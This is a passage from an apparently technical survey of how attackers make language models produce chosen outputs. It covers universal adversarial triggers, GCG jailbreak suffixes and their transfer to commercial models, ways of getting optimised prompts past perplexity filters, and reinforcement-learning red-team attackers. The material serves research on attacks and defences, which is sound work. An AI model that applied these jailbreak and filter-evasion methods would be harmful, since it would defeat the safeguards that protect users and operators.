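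In *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) prove the stronger result that transformers of a common design are almost always surjective, meaning that every output has some input. Each block of such a network computes f(LN(x)) + x, where LN rescales the vector x to a bounded size. An input x produces a chosen output y if x = y − f(LN(x)). Because f(LN(x)) is bounded, the right-hand side maps a large enough ball into itself, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem some x in that ball satisfies the equation. In a demonstration, they got GPT-2, a model from 2019, to output a 37-word sentence from a 2025 newspaper article.

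This theorem allows any vector as input, but a user can type only tokens, each of which has one fixed vector. Jiang and Haghtalab say that their theorems do not directly apply to prompt attacks on models that generate text token by token. The result is therefore at most suggestive of what an attacker could do through a chat window.

### Finding the input within a query budget

A proof that an input exists doesn't show how hard it is to find. Wolf and colleagues' construction requires sentences from P₋, which an attacker cannot extract from a deployed model. The attacker may be able to use a badly behaved copy of a similar open model instead, as in the Llama experiment. Without such a copy, the attacker has to search for the input. If one candidate message in a million works, a thousand random tries have about a 0.1 percent chance of success. Experiments are needed to measure how often trained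 attackers obtain chosen sentences.

An attacker who already knows the exact sentence they want may only need to ask the chatbot to repeat it. Jiang and Haghtalab point out that this gives the attacker no new information. The output could still embarrass the operator, but it would not help someone who wants weapon instructions they do not have.

*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) estimates reachable sets over several turns from sampled replies alone. If a reply can only be toxic or non-toxic, its formula requires 368 independent samples to detect, with 95 percent confidence, every outcome that has at least a 1 percent chance under the chosen distribution of inputs. This suits audits of ordinary use, but an attacker may be looking for an input far rarer than the threshold. Cheng and colleagues also found that models were seldom controllable even on simple tasks, but they call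 a model controllable only if the same outputs are reachable from every starting text. An attacker needs just one starting text that works, so a model that is not controllable in this sense may still be open to attack.

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, come closer to estimating how many queries the search takes. They prove that an attacker who learns at most I bits about a hidden property from each query needs at least log₂(1/ε)/I queries to determine it with error ε. For a 1 percent error, the minimum is 664 queries at 0.01 bits per query and about 66 at 0.1 bits. In tests on seven models, attacks needed about a thousand queries when they used only the text of replies, about a hundred when they also used token scores, and a few dozen when the model's reasoning was visible.

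The proof applies better to stealing a system prompt than to jailbreaking, because a jailbreaker has to make the chatbot produce an output and may succeed by luck on the first message. One of the attacks tested was the gradient search that Bhargava and colleagues used, so the thousand queries are a rough guide to how many an attacker with only query access would need.

### Filters outside the model

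Wolf and colleagues' theorem describes what the model generates, which a filter may still block. The closest safeguard to this that they analyse is best-of-n sampling, in which the system generates n replies and releases the one with the best behaviour score. This lengthens the required input by only ln(n)/β sentences, or fewer than five for a hundred replies in their worked example. Unlike a filter, which can reject all hundred replies, best-of-n always releases one.

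Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, tested filters that choose among several candidate replies. As filtering increased, the rate of harmful output fell, then levelled off above zero for every model and filter type. They judged harm by keywords, so some of the remaining replies counted as harmful may be refusals that name the forbidden subject.

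In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that for some language models no efficient filter can separate harmful prompts from innocent ones. Their construction hides the harmful request in a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but takes a set amount of computation to open, so the model has time to open it but a much faster filter does not. The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions, and Ball and colleagues concede that the model they construct may behave in a contrived way. The result rules out a general method of filtering prompts that works for every possible model, but good filters may still exist for the models that companies deploy.

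Their result on output filters holds even when the filter has more computing power than the model, but it concerns outputs whose harm is hard to judge, such as a business plan that quietly excludes certain clients. They note that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise.

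## Universal triggers, phrases that work in many conversations

A researcher can test whether a model will give offensive replies by writing the replies first and then searching for an input that produces each one. In 2018, He and Glass did this with full access to the models' weights. They trained small dialogue models on support chats about the Ubuntu operating system, recorded telephone calls and film subtitles. The chats and calls are mostly friendly, but the subtitles contain plenty of abuse. They wrote 200 malicious replies, such as "shut up", and varied them to get 1,000 target outputs. For comparison, they also searched for inputs that would produce 500 ordinary replies from the Ubuntu models and 500 random strings of common words.

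The search changes one word of the input at a time. Trying every word in a vocabulary of 10,000 to 30,000 would take too long, so the search first computes a gradient, which estimates how a small change at that position would affect the probability of the target. It then runs the model with each of the 100 most promising words, keeps the one that makes the target most probable, and moves to the next position. It sweeps through the input up to 50 times and repeats the process from ten starting points.

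With greedy decoding, the search found inputs that produced 65 percent of the ordinary replies on one Ubuntu model and 83 percent on another, so it usually works when a suitable input exists. It found no inputs for the malicious replies on the Ubuntu or telephone models, and inputs for 3 to 7 percent of them on the subtitle models. It never found an input for a random string.

For models that sample their replies, He and Glass counted a target reply as a hit if each of its words was at least as probable as the average word of a real reply and the input resembled ordinary text. About a tenth of the malicious targets were hits on the Ubuntu and subtitle models, and none were on the telephone models. When only the average over a target's words had to reach that threshold, the share rose to between 19 and 61 percent.

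These hits show only that the model rates some threats as highly as typical polite replies, not that anyone received them. For one Ubuntu model, the threshold is about 1.9 percent per word, so a four-word threat could pass even if the model's probability of producing it and its end marker were 0.019⁵, or about one in 400 million. Many hits are probably likelier than that, but an attacker with query access might still never see one.

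Friendly training data did not prevent this. More than 70 percent of the malicious replies that passed the stricter test on the Ubuntu data appear nowhere in that data. He and Glass suggest that the model learned "kill" from discussions of how to kill a computer process, and then generalised to threats.

They also tried a search that could use vectors matching no real word, which Jiang and Haghtalab's theorem assumes is possible. It found inputs for 63 percent of the ordinary replies and 1.7 percent of the malicious ones. When they replaced each vector with the closest real word, none of the inputs worked.

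### One trigger for every input

He and Glass needed a new search for each target. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked instead for a *universal trigger*, a fixed sequence of tokens that pushes a model toward the target output whatever text it is attached to. One model they attacked was GPT-2, which continues text and has no safety training. They wanted it to produce racist statements.

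Mehrabi, Beirami and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Conversational Agents against Imperceptible Toxicity Triggers*, write the quantity to maximise as

f(t) = Σ over y in Y of Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, t)

where t is the trigger and Y is a set of target texts. The inner sum is the logarithm of the probability of one whole text. Adding up many texts rewards a trigger that makes the whole class of content likelier, even if the model never produces any of the listed sentences. Wallace and colleagues' own formula instead minimises the sum of log(1 − p) over the target tokens. Both formulas reward a higher p, but with different emphasis. Raising a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.02 improves log p by 0.69 and log(1 − p) by only about 0.01, so the 2019 version gains most from tokens that are already likely.

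The search starts from a trigger that repeats one common token. For each position it computes the gradient of the loss (the quantity to minimise) and estimates the effect of every possible replacement as

(e′ − e) · ∇L

where e is the current token's vector, e′ is the candidate's and ∇L is the gradient. Suppose that vectors had only two numbers, the current token were at (1, 0) and the gradient were (0.5, −1). A candidate at (0, 1) differs from the current token by (−1, 1), which gives an estimated change of −1.5. A candidate at (2, 0) gives +0.5, so the search prefers the one at (0, 1). The estimate holds exactly only for tiny changes, so the search runs the model on the leading candidates to get their true loss. It also keeps several of the best partial triggers as it moves along, in case the best choice at one position turns out badly at the next.

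The search needed only thirty handwritten racist statements as targets, and it worked about as well without any sample user text. It produced a nonsensical trigger of six tokens. The researchers read 100 samples of GPT-2's output after the trigger and found an explicitly racist statement in 63. One of the six tokens names an ethnic group, but that token alone produced such statements in only 2 percent of samples. The trigger also worked on a version of GPT-2 three times as large, producing racist statements in 58 percent of samples.

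Finding a trigger requires the model's weights, because the search uses gradients, but anyone who can send text to the model can use the trigger. As Wallace and colleagues point out, one person with the weights can find a trigger and distribute it to anyone.

### Perplexity and the filter built on it

Most of these triggers are gibberish, which makes them easy to detect. The usual measure is *perplexity*, which the survey *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024) defines for a text of n tokens as

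PPL = exp( −(1/n) · Σ log P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁) )

The probabilities come from a language model. If the model gives every token a probability of 1/40, the perplexity is 40, as if it were choosing among 40 equally likely tokens at each step. Predictable text has low perplexity. A *perplexity filter* computes the perplexity of each incoming message and rejects those above a threshold.

A long message can hide a short trigger from a perplexity filter. If 80 ordinary tokens with a perplexity of 40 are followed by 20 tokens of gibberish with a perplexity of 100,000, the whole message scores only about 190, because the formula averages logarithms. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) therefore also tested a windowed filter, which scores the message in short stretches and would detect the gibberish's high perplexity.

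Ordinary messages can also have high perplexity. In an example from *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024), the sentence "This film is good" has a perplexity of 137, and doubling the final letter raises it to 1,045. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) warns of false alarms on code, web addresses and mathematics. In the *Baseline Defenses* tests, about one in ten harmless prompts set off the filter, a high rate for a public chatbot.

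### Triggers that fit the conversation

Mehrabi and colleagues adapted universal triggers to dialogue in two ways. They began by adding a term to the objective for the probability of the trigger itself:

f_LM(t) = f(t) + Σ over y in Y of Σⱼ log P(tⱼ | t₁, …, tⱼ₋₁)

A trigger now has to be both effective and predictable as text. But even a fluent trigger may be unrelated to the conversation in which the attacker uses it.

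Their other method uses the gradient search only to find single-word triggers. The attacker gives each word and the conversation so far to a dialogue model, which writes a full message containing the word. This produces ten candidate messages that more or less fit the conversation. Toxicity classifiers score them, and in the most effective version the attacker sends the most toxic one.

In the experiment, two copies of DialoGPT, an open dialogue model, held 100 conversations of ten turns each. Half started from neutral encyclopedia topics and half from more sensitive Reddit material. The attacking copy sent its attack message on the third turn. The average perplexity of the attack messages, measured with GPT-2, was about 10⁷ for the original triggers, 10⁴ with the fluency term and 160 for the messages that the dialogue model wrote. It was about 39 for conversation without an attack.

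Three people rated each attacked conversation and judged about 20 percent of the replies toxic. The rate was similar for all three attacks, so making the message fluent reduced success little, if at all. Conversations on neutral topics were no safer. Attacks the researchers typed themselves succeeded in about 10 percent of cases.

Mehrabi and colleagues checked whether the attack was just exploiting the classifiers' mistakes by letting the attacker use one classifier and grading the replies with two others. The attack still worked, which, together with the human ratings, is good evidence that the replies were toxic. But the attacker had unusual advantages, because it could use the target's weights to find trigger words and it wrote its messages with the same model it was attacking.

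### What fluency costs the attacker

A perplexity filter, which rejects surprising text, could easily block messages with a perplexity of 10⁷, but it could hardly block those at 160 without also blocking people who make typing errors. The readable suffixes in *AutoDAN* (2023) had a perplexity of 12, while the median for normal user prompts was 126, so a filter will pass these suffixes more readily than most real messages. In Google's Gemini tests, the perplexity filter was very good at catching unreadable attacks but poor at catching readable ones.

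In Mehrabi and colleagues' experiment, the fluent messages that worked best also tended to be toxic. In the most effective version of the attack, they had an average Perspective score of 0.61, above the 0.5 at which the researchers called a text toxic. When the attacker instead chose the least toxic of the ten candidates, that average fell to 0.10, but the attack became the least effective version, and the average score of the replies fell from 0.21 to 0.11. The messages that the paper calls imperceptible are therefore hard to detect with a perplexity filter, but a toxicity filter on the input would catch many of the most effective ones.

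How hard it is to get optimised gibberish past a filter depends on the filter and on the attacker's effort. In *Baseline Defenses*, attacks with a fluency term in their objective almost always passed the plain filter, but only 20 percent passed the windowed one. Giving fluency any more weight made the attacks ineffective.

*An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2024) reports a much smaller drop in success when attacks must pass a filter. The filter scores every stretch of eight tokens by how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs in a very large body of text, with a threshold that lets 99.9 percent of normal text through. Averaged over ten open safety-trained models, redesigning a gradient-based attack to pass the filter lowered its success rate from 28 to 24 percent. An attack that changes tokens at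 random and keeps the improvements fell from 89 to 82 percent. Three attacks designed to produce fluent text succeeded only 10 to 22 percent of the time, even without a filter. The losses are small partly because the threshold was very lenient, to avoid blocking ordinary users. The random search also wraps the request in a handwritten template, which may account for some of its success.

### Optimised suffixes against safety-trained models

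*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) extended universal triggers to models trained to refuse requests, which GPT-2 was not. The attack leaves a harmful request unchanged and adds a 20-token suffix after it. The suffix is chosen to maximize the probability that the reply opens by agreeing to the request, because a model that has begun to comply tends to continue.

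The algorithm, greedy coordinate gradient or GCG, resembles Wallace and colleagues' search. At each step it uses gradients to list 256 promising replacements for every position in the suffix, draws 512 replacements at random from all the lists, runs the model on each and keeps the best. An earlier method tried replacements at only one position per step. For the safety-trained Llama 2 7B, this small change raised the success rate of a suffix optimised on 25 requests from 35 to 84 percent on 100 new requests. Over 500 steps the search runs the model about 256,000 times for a single request, far more than an operator would probably tolerate from one user.

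Zou and colleagues therefore ran the search on open models and sent the finished suffixes to commercial ones. Of 388 harmful requests, the best single suffix worked on 47 percent with GPT-3.5 and 35 percent with GPT-4. At least one of four suffixes worked on 87 percent of the requests with GPT-3.5, 47 percent with GPT-4 and 2 percent with Claude 2. Without a suffix, GPT-3.5 complied with 2 percent of the requests and GPT-4 with 8 percent. The researchers suspect that the GPT models were the most vulnerable because the suffixes were optimised on Vicuna, an open model trained on ChatGPT's outputs.

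Universality here means that one suffix works for many requests, usually at the start of a session. It is little evidence that a suffix will work after a long conversation. The paper describes one example, which the researchers worked out by hand, in which an earlier turn helped. A suffix worked on Claude 2 after a harmless-looking word game that substituted other words for key terms in the request.

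*Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) challenged the claim that suffixes transfer between models. The researchers repeated the method on 13 open models, judging replies with a safety classifier instead of checking for refusal phrases. They too found transfer to GPT-3.5, but little to GPT-4. On average, the suffixes did not raise the success rate on three models trained for safety on human preferences. Suffixes optimised on the 7B version of Llama 2 failed on the 13B version, and vice versa. Models trained to refuse only by imitating example answers were much easier to attack. The 2023 transfer rates therefore probably depended a good deal on which models Zou and colleagues tested.

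### Why some suffixes are more universal than others

In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) optimised 1,200 suffixes on a small Gemma model, each for a single request, and tested them on 741 requests. Most worked on more than 2 percent of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20 to 60 percent. An attacker can therefore get a fairly universal suffix by luck, without optimising for many requests at once.

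The input ends with a few formatting tokens that mark where the model's turn begins. Ben-Tov and colleagues found that a successful suffix dominates the information reaching these tokens, while the harmful request contributes very little. When they cut the connection from the suffix to those tokens, the attack nearly always failed. More universal suffixes dominated more strongly. Weakening this effect at least halved the attacks' success and did little harm to the model's usefulness, but it requires control of the model's internals.

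In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) optimised 10,000 suffixes on each of four models. They measured how far each suffix moved the model's internal state away from a *refusal direction*, the average difference between its states on harmful and harmless requests. Suffixes that moved it further were more likely to work on other requests. How similar two requests were in meaning only weakly predicted whether the same suffix would work on both. Suffixes from a more resistant Llama model worked better on a less resistant Qwen model than Qwen suffixes did on Llama.

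### Transfer and query-only search on recent models

Results from 2026 suggest that triggers now transfer mostly within model families, and sometimes not even there. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) optimised gibberish on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and tried the attacks that worked there on seven other models. These attacks succeeded 22 to 36 percent of the time on larger Qwen models, but less than 2 percent of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and at most 7.7 percent on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The attack text sat in e-mails and files that an AI agent read for its user, and success required the agent to carry out an action, which is harder than getting a chatbot to say something. The commercial models date from 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them.

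*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) also found that suffixes made for a Mistral model never worked on Gemma models. In *Snare* (2026), suffixes that worked on a base model failed completely after that model received light further training. An operator who adapts an open model may therefore gain some protection from suffixes made for the original, though an attacker who obtains the adapted weights can search for new ones. Even full access to a model does not guarantee success. *AnchorRep* (2026) reports that GCG, with such access, succeeded on 77 percent of requests to a Mistral model but only 5 percent on Llama 3 8B.

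Attackers who lack the target model's weights can search for triggers by querying it. In one common design, a language model writes candidate messages, a judge scores the target's replies, and the attacking model revises the best candidates. Other methods, such as the one in *GASP* (2024), generate readable suffixes directly. Hofer and colleagues found that searching by query had a 45 percent success rate on Qwen3-4B, compared with 24 percent for searching with gradients. In a smaller comparison, choosing replacement tokens at random did about as well as choosing them by gradient. If these results hold more widely, keeping a model's weights secret protects it less than the early papers implied.

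GPT-5 resisted the query search much better, with under 5 percent of attempts succeeding. But across four independent searches, texts designed to work on many tasks succeeded at least once for 30 percent of the combinations of user task and attacker goal. They never worked in a subject area that the search had not covered, so they were universal only in a narrow sense on this model.

Universal triggers seem to hold up better when the target output is a single word. *FlipJev* (2026) attacked models that return a decision, such as yes or no, rather than conversation. One short suffix per dataset reversed 114 of 264 decisions on new documents, while a neutral note reversed none. The search for suffixes used no gradients, but it needed the probability of the answer "no".

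The search algorithms are also still improving. In *Claudini* (2026), an AI research agent designed new ones, and the best reached an average loss of 1.85, against 4.43 for GCG. A lower loss on an open model does not necessarily make a suffix work better on other models, since Zou and colleagues found that running the search for too long made their suffixes transfer less well. An attacker can instead adapt a borrowed suffix to the new target by trial and error. *Can Reinforcement Learning Unlock the Hidden Dangers in Aligned Large Language Models?* (2024) did this with suffixes from Vicuna. Training on a Mistral model's responses raised their success rate on that model by 4 to 5 percentage points. This is modest evidence for the method, because the starting rate was close to 90 percent and any reply without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success.

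## Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

An attacker can train a language model to write the messages instead of searching for each one separately. The usual method is *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and gradually makes the better-rewarded actions more likely. The attacking model is the *policy*, the rule that gives every possible action a probability. Its action is a message, the target model is the environment that responds to it, and the reward measures how close the response comes to the target output. Liu and colleagues applied this method to small dialogue models in papers from 2019 and 2020. Later researchers used much larger language models as attackers, and some also used these attackers to train safer targets.

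### The REINFORCE gradient

Let π_θ(S) be the probability that an attacker with weights θ writes the message S, and R(S) the reward for that message. Training looks for weights that give a high average reward,

J(θ) = Σ π_θ(S) · R(S)

where the sum covers every possible message. Only π_θ depends on the weights, so the gradient is

∇J(θ) = Σ R(S) · ∇π_θ(S)

No computer could add up that many terms. However, ∇π_θ(S) equals π_θ(S) · ∇log π_θ(S), and substituting this turns the sum into an average over messages that the attacker itself writes:

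∇J(θ) = Σ π_θ(S) · R(S) · ∇log π_θ(S) = E[ R(S) · ∇log π_θ(S) ]

A sample of messages is enough to estimate an average. The log-probability of a message is the sum of the log-probabilities of its words, so for N sampled messages

∇J(θ) ≈ (1/N) Σᵢ Σₜ R(Sᵢ) · ∇log π_θ(aᵢₜ | earlier words of Sᵢ)

where aᵢₜ is word t of message i. This is the REINFORCE estimate, in the form that Liu and colleagues reach in 2020. Their 2019 formula has an extra π_θ inside the average, which is probably a slip in writing. Taken literally, it would make each sample count in proportion to its own probability, and the attacker would learn almost nothing from unlikely messages.

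The formula does not require the target model's weights, because R(S) is just a number and the only gradient is that of the attacker's own model. Unlike the gradient searches for universal triggers, the method therefore suits an attacker with query access.

Suppose an attacker chooses with equal probability between two messages that earn rewards of 0.9 and 0.4. The average reward is 0.65. If the policy keeps one adjustable score per message, one exact gradient step of size 1 raises the probability of the better message from 50 to about 56 percent. Estimating the gradient from sampled messages is noisier. If the attacker tries only the worse message, its reward of 0.4 is still positive, so the step makes that message more likely. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline, such as the average reward, from each reward so that below-average messages become less likely.

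### One attacker for many targets

In *Say What I Want*, Liu and colleagues trained a Reverse Dialogue Generator, a network that takes a desired reply and produces a message that might elicit it. They first sent 160,000 Twitter posts to the target model, collected the replies, and trained the generator to reconstruct each post from its reply. Then they used the same replies as target outputs for reinforcement learning. The generator wrote a message, the target model answered, and the reward was the similarity between the answer and the target output, measured by averaged word vectors. They set rewards below 0.5 to zero.

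The attack used the trained generator to write its 50 or 200 most probable messages for a target output, sent them all to the target model, and kept the message that got the best reply.

Trying many messages helped considerably more than reinforcement learning did. For real Twitter replies of one to three words, the messages that people had originally answered with those replies gave an average similarity of 0.439. With a single guess, the generator scored 0.446 after its first round of training and 0.486 after reinforcement learning. After reinforcement learning, it averaged 0.599 with 50 tries and 0.621 with 200. Longer targets followed the same pattern. The researchers did not give the generator from the first round 50 or 200 tries, and it might have come close to the final scores without any reinforcement learning.

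### A new attacker for every target

The 2020 system by Liu and colleagues uses a small language model as its policy. They first trained the model on about 1.9 million tweets so that it would write plausible messages from the start. For each target word or sentence, reinforcement learning starts again from this model and adapts it until a message succeeds.

In the plain REINFORCE estimate, every word in a message gets the same reward, including words that did nothing or did harm. Liu and colleagues therefore estimate a separate reward for each word. After word t, the policy completes the message several times, the target model answers every completed version, and the average reward becomes the reward for that word:

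R(S₁:ₜ) = (1/n) Σⱼ R(Sⱼ)

Here S₁:ₜ is the message up to word t, and S₁ to Sₙ are n complete messages that begin with it. Suppose five completions after the third word have an average reward of 0.6, and five after the fourth have an average of 0.4. The fourth word probably made success less likely, and its lower reward reflects this even if the original message did fairly well.

Early in training nearly all messages fail, so the rewards give little guidance. The researchers therefore collect the highest-scoring completions in each round, which they call "pacesetter" samples, and train the policy to imitate them. This supervised step needs no further queries because the target model has already answered those messages.

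The tests used 200 common words and 50 malicious words, which a chatbot should avoid. The system got the target model to use 65 percent of the common words, in 12.64 rounds on average, and 30 percent of the malicious words, in 38.73 rounds. These percentages understate the difference in difficulty, because for malicious words the system sampled twice as many messages per round and had up to 100 rounds instead of 50.

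### Counting the queries

This attack needs many queries because it samples several completions for each word in a message. For common words, each round has five messages of at most five words, with five completions per word, so it uses at most 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 queries. For malicious words, the system samples ten messages per round, which raises the limit to 250 queries. A success therefore took up to about 1,600 queries for a common word and 9,700 for a malicious one.

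Failed attempts also use queries. The attacker sent up to 6,250 queries for each common word it failed to elicit, and up to 25,000 for each malicious one. If these queries are spread over the successes, each common word elicited took up to about 4,900 queries and each malicious word up to about 68,000. A developer could send this many queries to its own model, but a public service could easily notice one user sending tens of thousands of short messages. The word attack also needs the target model's word probabilities, which a chat window does not show.

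Liu and colleagues do not report how well the untrained policy would have done with the same number of queries. This is a serious gap for the common words, which came from the 800 most frequent words on Twitter. Some of them would probably appear in the replies to 1,600 ordinary messages.

The 2019 generator's first 160,000 queries come to about 133 for each of the 1,200 target outputs in the tests, and reinforcement learning added at least one query per training target. After that, each new target needs only 50 or 200 queries. The 2020 system needed 200,000 queries beforehand and could then use up to 12,500 on one target sentence. It did somewhat better, with average similarities of 0.69 to 0.75 for real Twitter replies, compared with 0.62 to 0.73 for the generator with 200 tries.

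### Testing the similarity results

For target sentences, Liu and colleagues report success rates of 85 to 100 percent at a similarity threshold of 0.5. Ordinary messages already come close to that threshold. If half of them reached it, five independent tries would succeed about 97 percent of the time. The attack began with five messages and could send thousands more.

The average similarities are better evidence. They rose from 0.44 with ordinary messages to 0.69 with the attack for the shortest targets, and from 0.57 to 0.75 for the longest, so the attack moved the replies towards the targets. But these figures compare the best of many attack attempts with a single ordinary message. A fairer test would have allowed ordinary messages the same number of tries.

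Success at higher similarity thresholds depended on the kind of target. When the target was a reply the model had given to other tweets, the attack reached a similarity of 0.8 for 34.5 percent of the shortest targets and more than about 80 percent of the longer ones. It did markedly worse on sentences written by people. Dialogue models of this period gave the same stock replies to many different messages, and the attack began by looking up the closest matches among 200,000 stored replies. Some of the model's own sentences may have been among them word for word, in which case the attacker could look up an old message instead of learning a new one.

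Both systems also attack in a single turn. The attacker learns from the replies, but each attempt starts a new session.

### Language models attacking language models

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, replaced the small attacking network with a large language model. *Red teaming* means attacking a system to find its faults before others do. Both the attacker and the target were versions of DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model Gopher. The attacker wrote opening questions, and a classifier judged whether the target's replies were offensive.

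They began without any training, by asking the model to continue a list of questions one might ask someone. Of half a million questions, 3.7 percent drew an offensive reply, which gave 18,444 failures. They then trained the attacker on the successful questions, and finally applied reinforcement learning with the reward

R = −log(1 − p)

where p is the classifier's probability that the reply is offensive. This reward grows steeply near certainty: it is about 0.7 at p = 0.5, 2.3 at 0.9 and 4.6 at 0.99. Training also included a *KL penalty*, which measures how far the attacker's word probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as, and discourages it from moving too far.

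With the weakest penalty, more than 40 percent of the attacker's questions drew an offensive reply. However, 78 percent of them contained the word "invisible", because asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible worked well. Thousands of such questions reveal little more than one does. A stronger penalty gave more varied questions but fewer offensive replies. At one setting, the attacker's questions were about as effective and varied as those of people paid to provoke a chatbot.

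Many of the questions were harmless in themselves. The classifier labelled at most 19 percent of the reinforcement-learning attackers' questions as offensive, compared with 36 percent of the questions written by people, so a filter on incoming messages would have let most of the attackers' questions through. Perez and colleagues found that classifiers that ignored the conversation, such as Perspective API, performed poorly at classifying replies. They trained their own classifier, which received the dialogue history along with the reply.

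They let the two models converse for up to eight messages each, but here they only instructed the attacker to be provocative and did not train it on the outcome. The share of offensive replies tended to rise as the conversations went on, and a reply was more likely to be offensive if more of the earlier ones had been. This could mean that the conversation history made the model's replies worse, but some conversations may simply have been on worse subjects from the start.

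### Why attackers repeat themselves, and rewards for novelty

Maximising average reward gives an attacker no reason to vary its messages. If two messages always succeed, a policy that sends only one of them earns as much as a policy that alternates. In practice, whichever message the attacker happens to sample more often gets reinforced more often, and the attacker gradually stops sending the other.

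Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, added rewards for novelty to the attacker's training. One reward is lower when a message repeats phrases from earlier messages, and another is lower when its meaning is similar to theirs, as measured by sentence vectors. They also added an *entropy bonus*, which rewards randomness in the choice of words. The bonus alone helped little, since an attacker can vary its words at random and still return to the same few ideas. With the novelty rewards and the bonus together, the attacker found more varied messages and was at least as effective as one trained only for success.

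They also tested a version of Llama 2 with extensive safety training and found 196 messages that drew replies a classifier rated as toxic. But the examples they print are doubtful. In one, the model politely explains that a language model cannot become a doctor, and the classifier gives this a 94 percent probability of being toxic. An attacker trained against a classifier will find the classifier's errors as readily as the target model's faults, and rewarding novelty may help it find more of those errors.

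In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) gave the attacker a different goal for each example and rewarded it for differing from its own previous attempts. Because the goals already differed in subject, the researchers removed the part of each message's vector that reflected the goal and compared only the rest, which they took to represent style and tactics. They multiplied the separate rewards together, so a high score on one could not make up for failing at another.

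The target was GPT-4 Turbo. An attacker trained only for success succeeded 96 percent of the time, but its diversity score, the average distance between its messages, was just 0.02. An untrained attacker scored 0.24 for diversity and succeeded 1 percent of the time. The new method succeeded 79 percent of the time, with a diversity score of 0.14. Each of its steps is a separate attempt rather than a turn in a conversation, because the attacker can draw on its earlier attempts but the target model receives each message without the earlier ones.

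These success rates count any reply that a moderation classifier flagged. When Beutel and colleagues instead counted replies that met the attacker's assigned goal, success fell to zero for the attacker trained only for success, 3 percent for the new method, and 15 percent for a simpler version of it. The attackers had mostly learned to produce unsafe text of some kind, regardless of the assigned goal. This may be acceptable to a developer looking for faults, but it is weak evidence that such an attacker can obtain a chosen output.

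*PIPETTE* (2026) reports that attackers can earn novelty rewards by rewording a few strategies, and it rewards coverage of new strategies instead. *CoFiBreak* (2026), which trains attackers for conversations of several turns, points out that the distance between two messages is a poor measure of whether their tactics differ, because it depends partly on what the messages ask for. It rewards its attacker for trying different strategies, and the attacker found 1.6 to 2 times as many successful strategies as the strongest alternative.

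Two studies have looked more closely at how the narrowing happens. Both use *group-relative policy optimisation*, or GRPO, a descendant of REINFORCE that is now common. The attacker writes a group of messages for the same request, and each message's weight in the update is

A = (r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

where r is its reward. If 4 of 16 messages succeed, each success gets a weight of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all 16 fail, every weight is zero and the attacker learns nothing from that request.

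Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained an attacker and its target together in three separate runs, rewarding the attacker only for success. After 24 updates, the spread of the attacker's messages fell to between 61 and 63 percent of its original value, while its success rate rose by 58 to 81 percentage points. Each run took 36,864 queries to the target, which is again more practical for a developer than for an outsider.

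In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) found that the attacker narrowed sooner against a fixed target than against one that was also learning, which suggests that the narrowing doesn't depend on the target learning to refuse everything else. After 12 updates, the attacker retained about half of its original spread against the fixed target and 89 percent against the learning one. Messages that resembled earlier successes succeeded 10 to 15 percentage points more often than those that resembled earlier failures, so the reward kept reinforcing them. There was only one run per condition, and the exact sizes of these differences are uncertain.

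### Which turn earned the reward

Training an attacker to hold a conversation raises the problem of *credit assignment*, which is working out how much each turn contributed to the result. The same problem arises on a smaller scale when rewarding the words in a message. For example, if a conversation reaches the target output at the fifth turn, the first turn may have set up a useful context, the second may have been a waste, and the third may have nearly caused a refusal.

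The simplest way to reward an attacker's turns is to give each one the reward of the whole conversation. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025), a survey of AI agents that carry out research over many steps, calls this simple and robust but slow to credit early steps that matter. Useless turns appear about as often in failed conversations as in successful ones, so their credit cancels out, but only with a lot of data. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) argues that most trained attackers still rely on this kind of reward, and so struggle to learn which turn caused a success.

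The opposite approach scores each reply separately. This gives the attacker more feedback, but it can undervalue the early turns that escalation depends on. If the five replies score 0, 0, 0, 0.2 and 1, the first three turns get no reward, even if the last reply would have been impossible without them.

*MJ* (2026) combines the two by giving each turn credit for its immediate progress and for what it makes possible later. A standard way to compute future credit is to give each turn a fixed fraction of the next turn's total credit. With a fraction of one half, the five turns above would earn about 0.09, 0.18, 0.35, 0.7 and 1. In *There are Levels to It* (2025), one part of the system learns the value of whole messages and another assigns credit to the words in them.

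An attacker could also adapt the method from 2020 and play out the rest of the conversation several times from each turn. For five conversations of five turns, with five continuations from every turn before the last, this would take 275 queries instead of 25. The attacker would also need to be able to return to an earlier point in a conversation.

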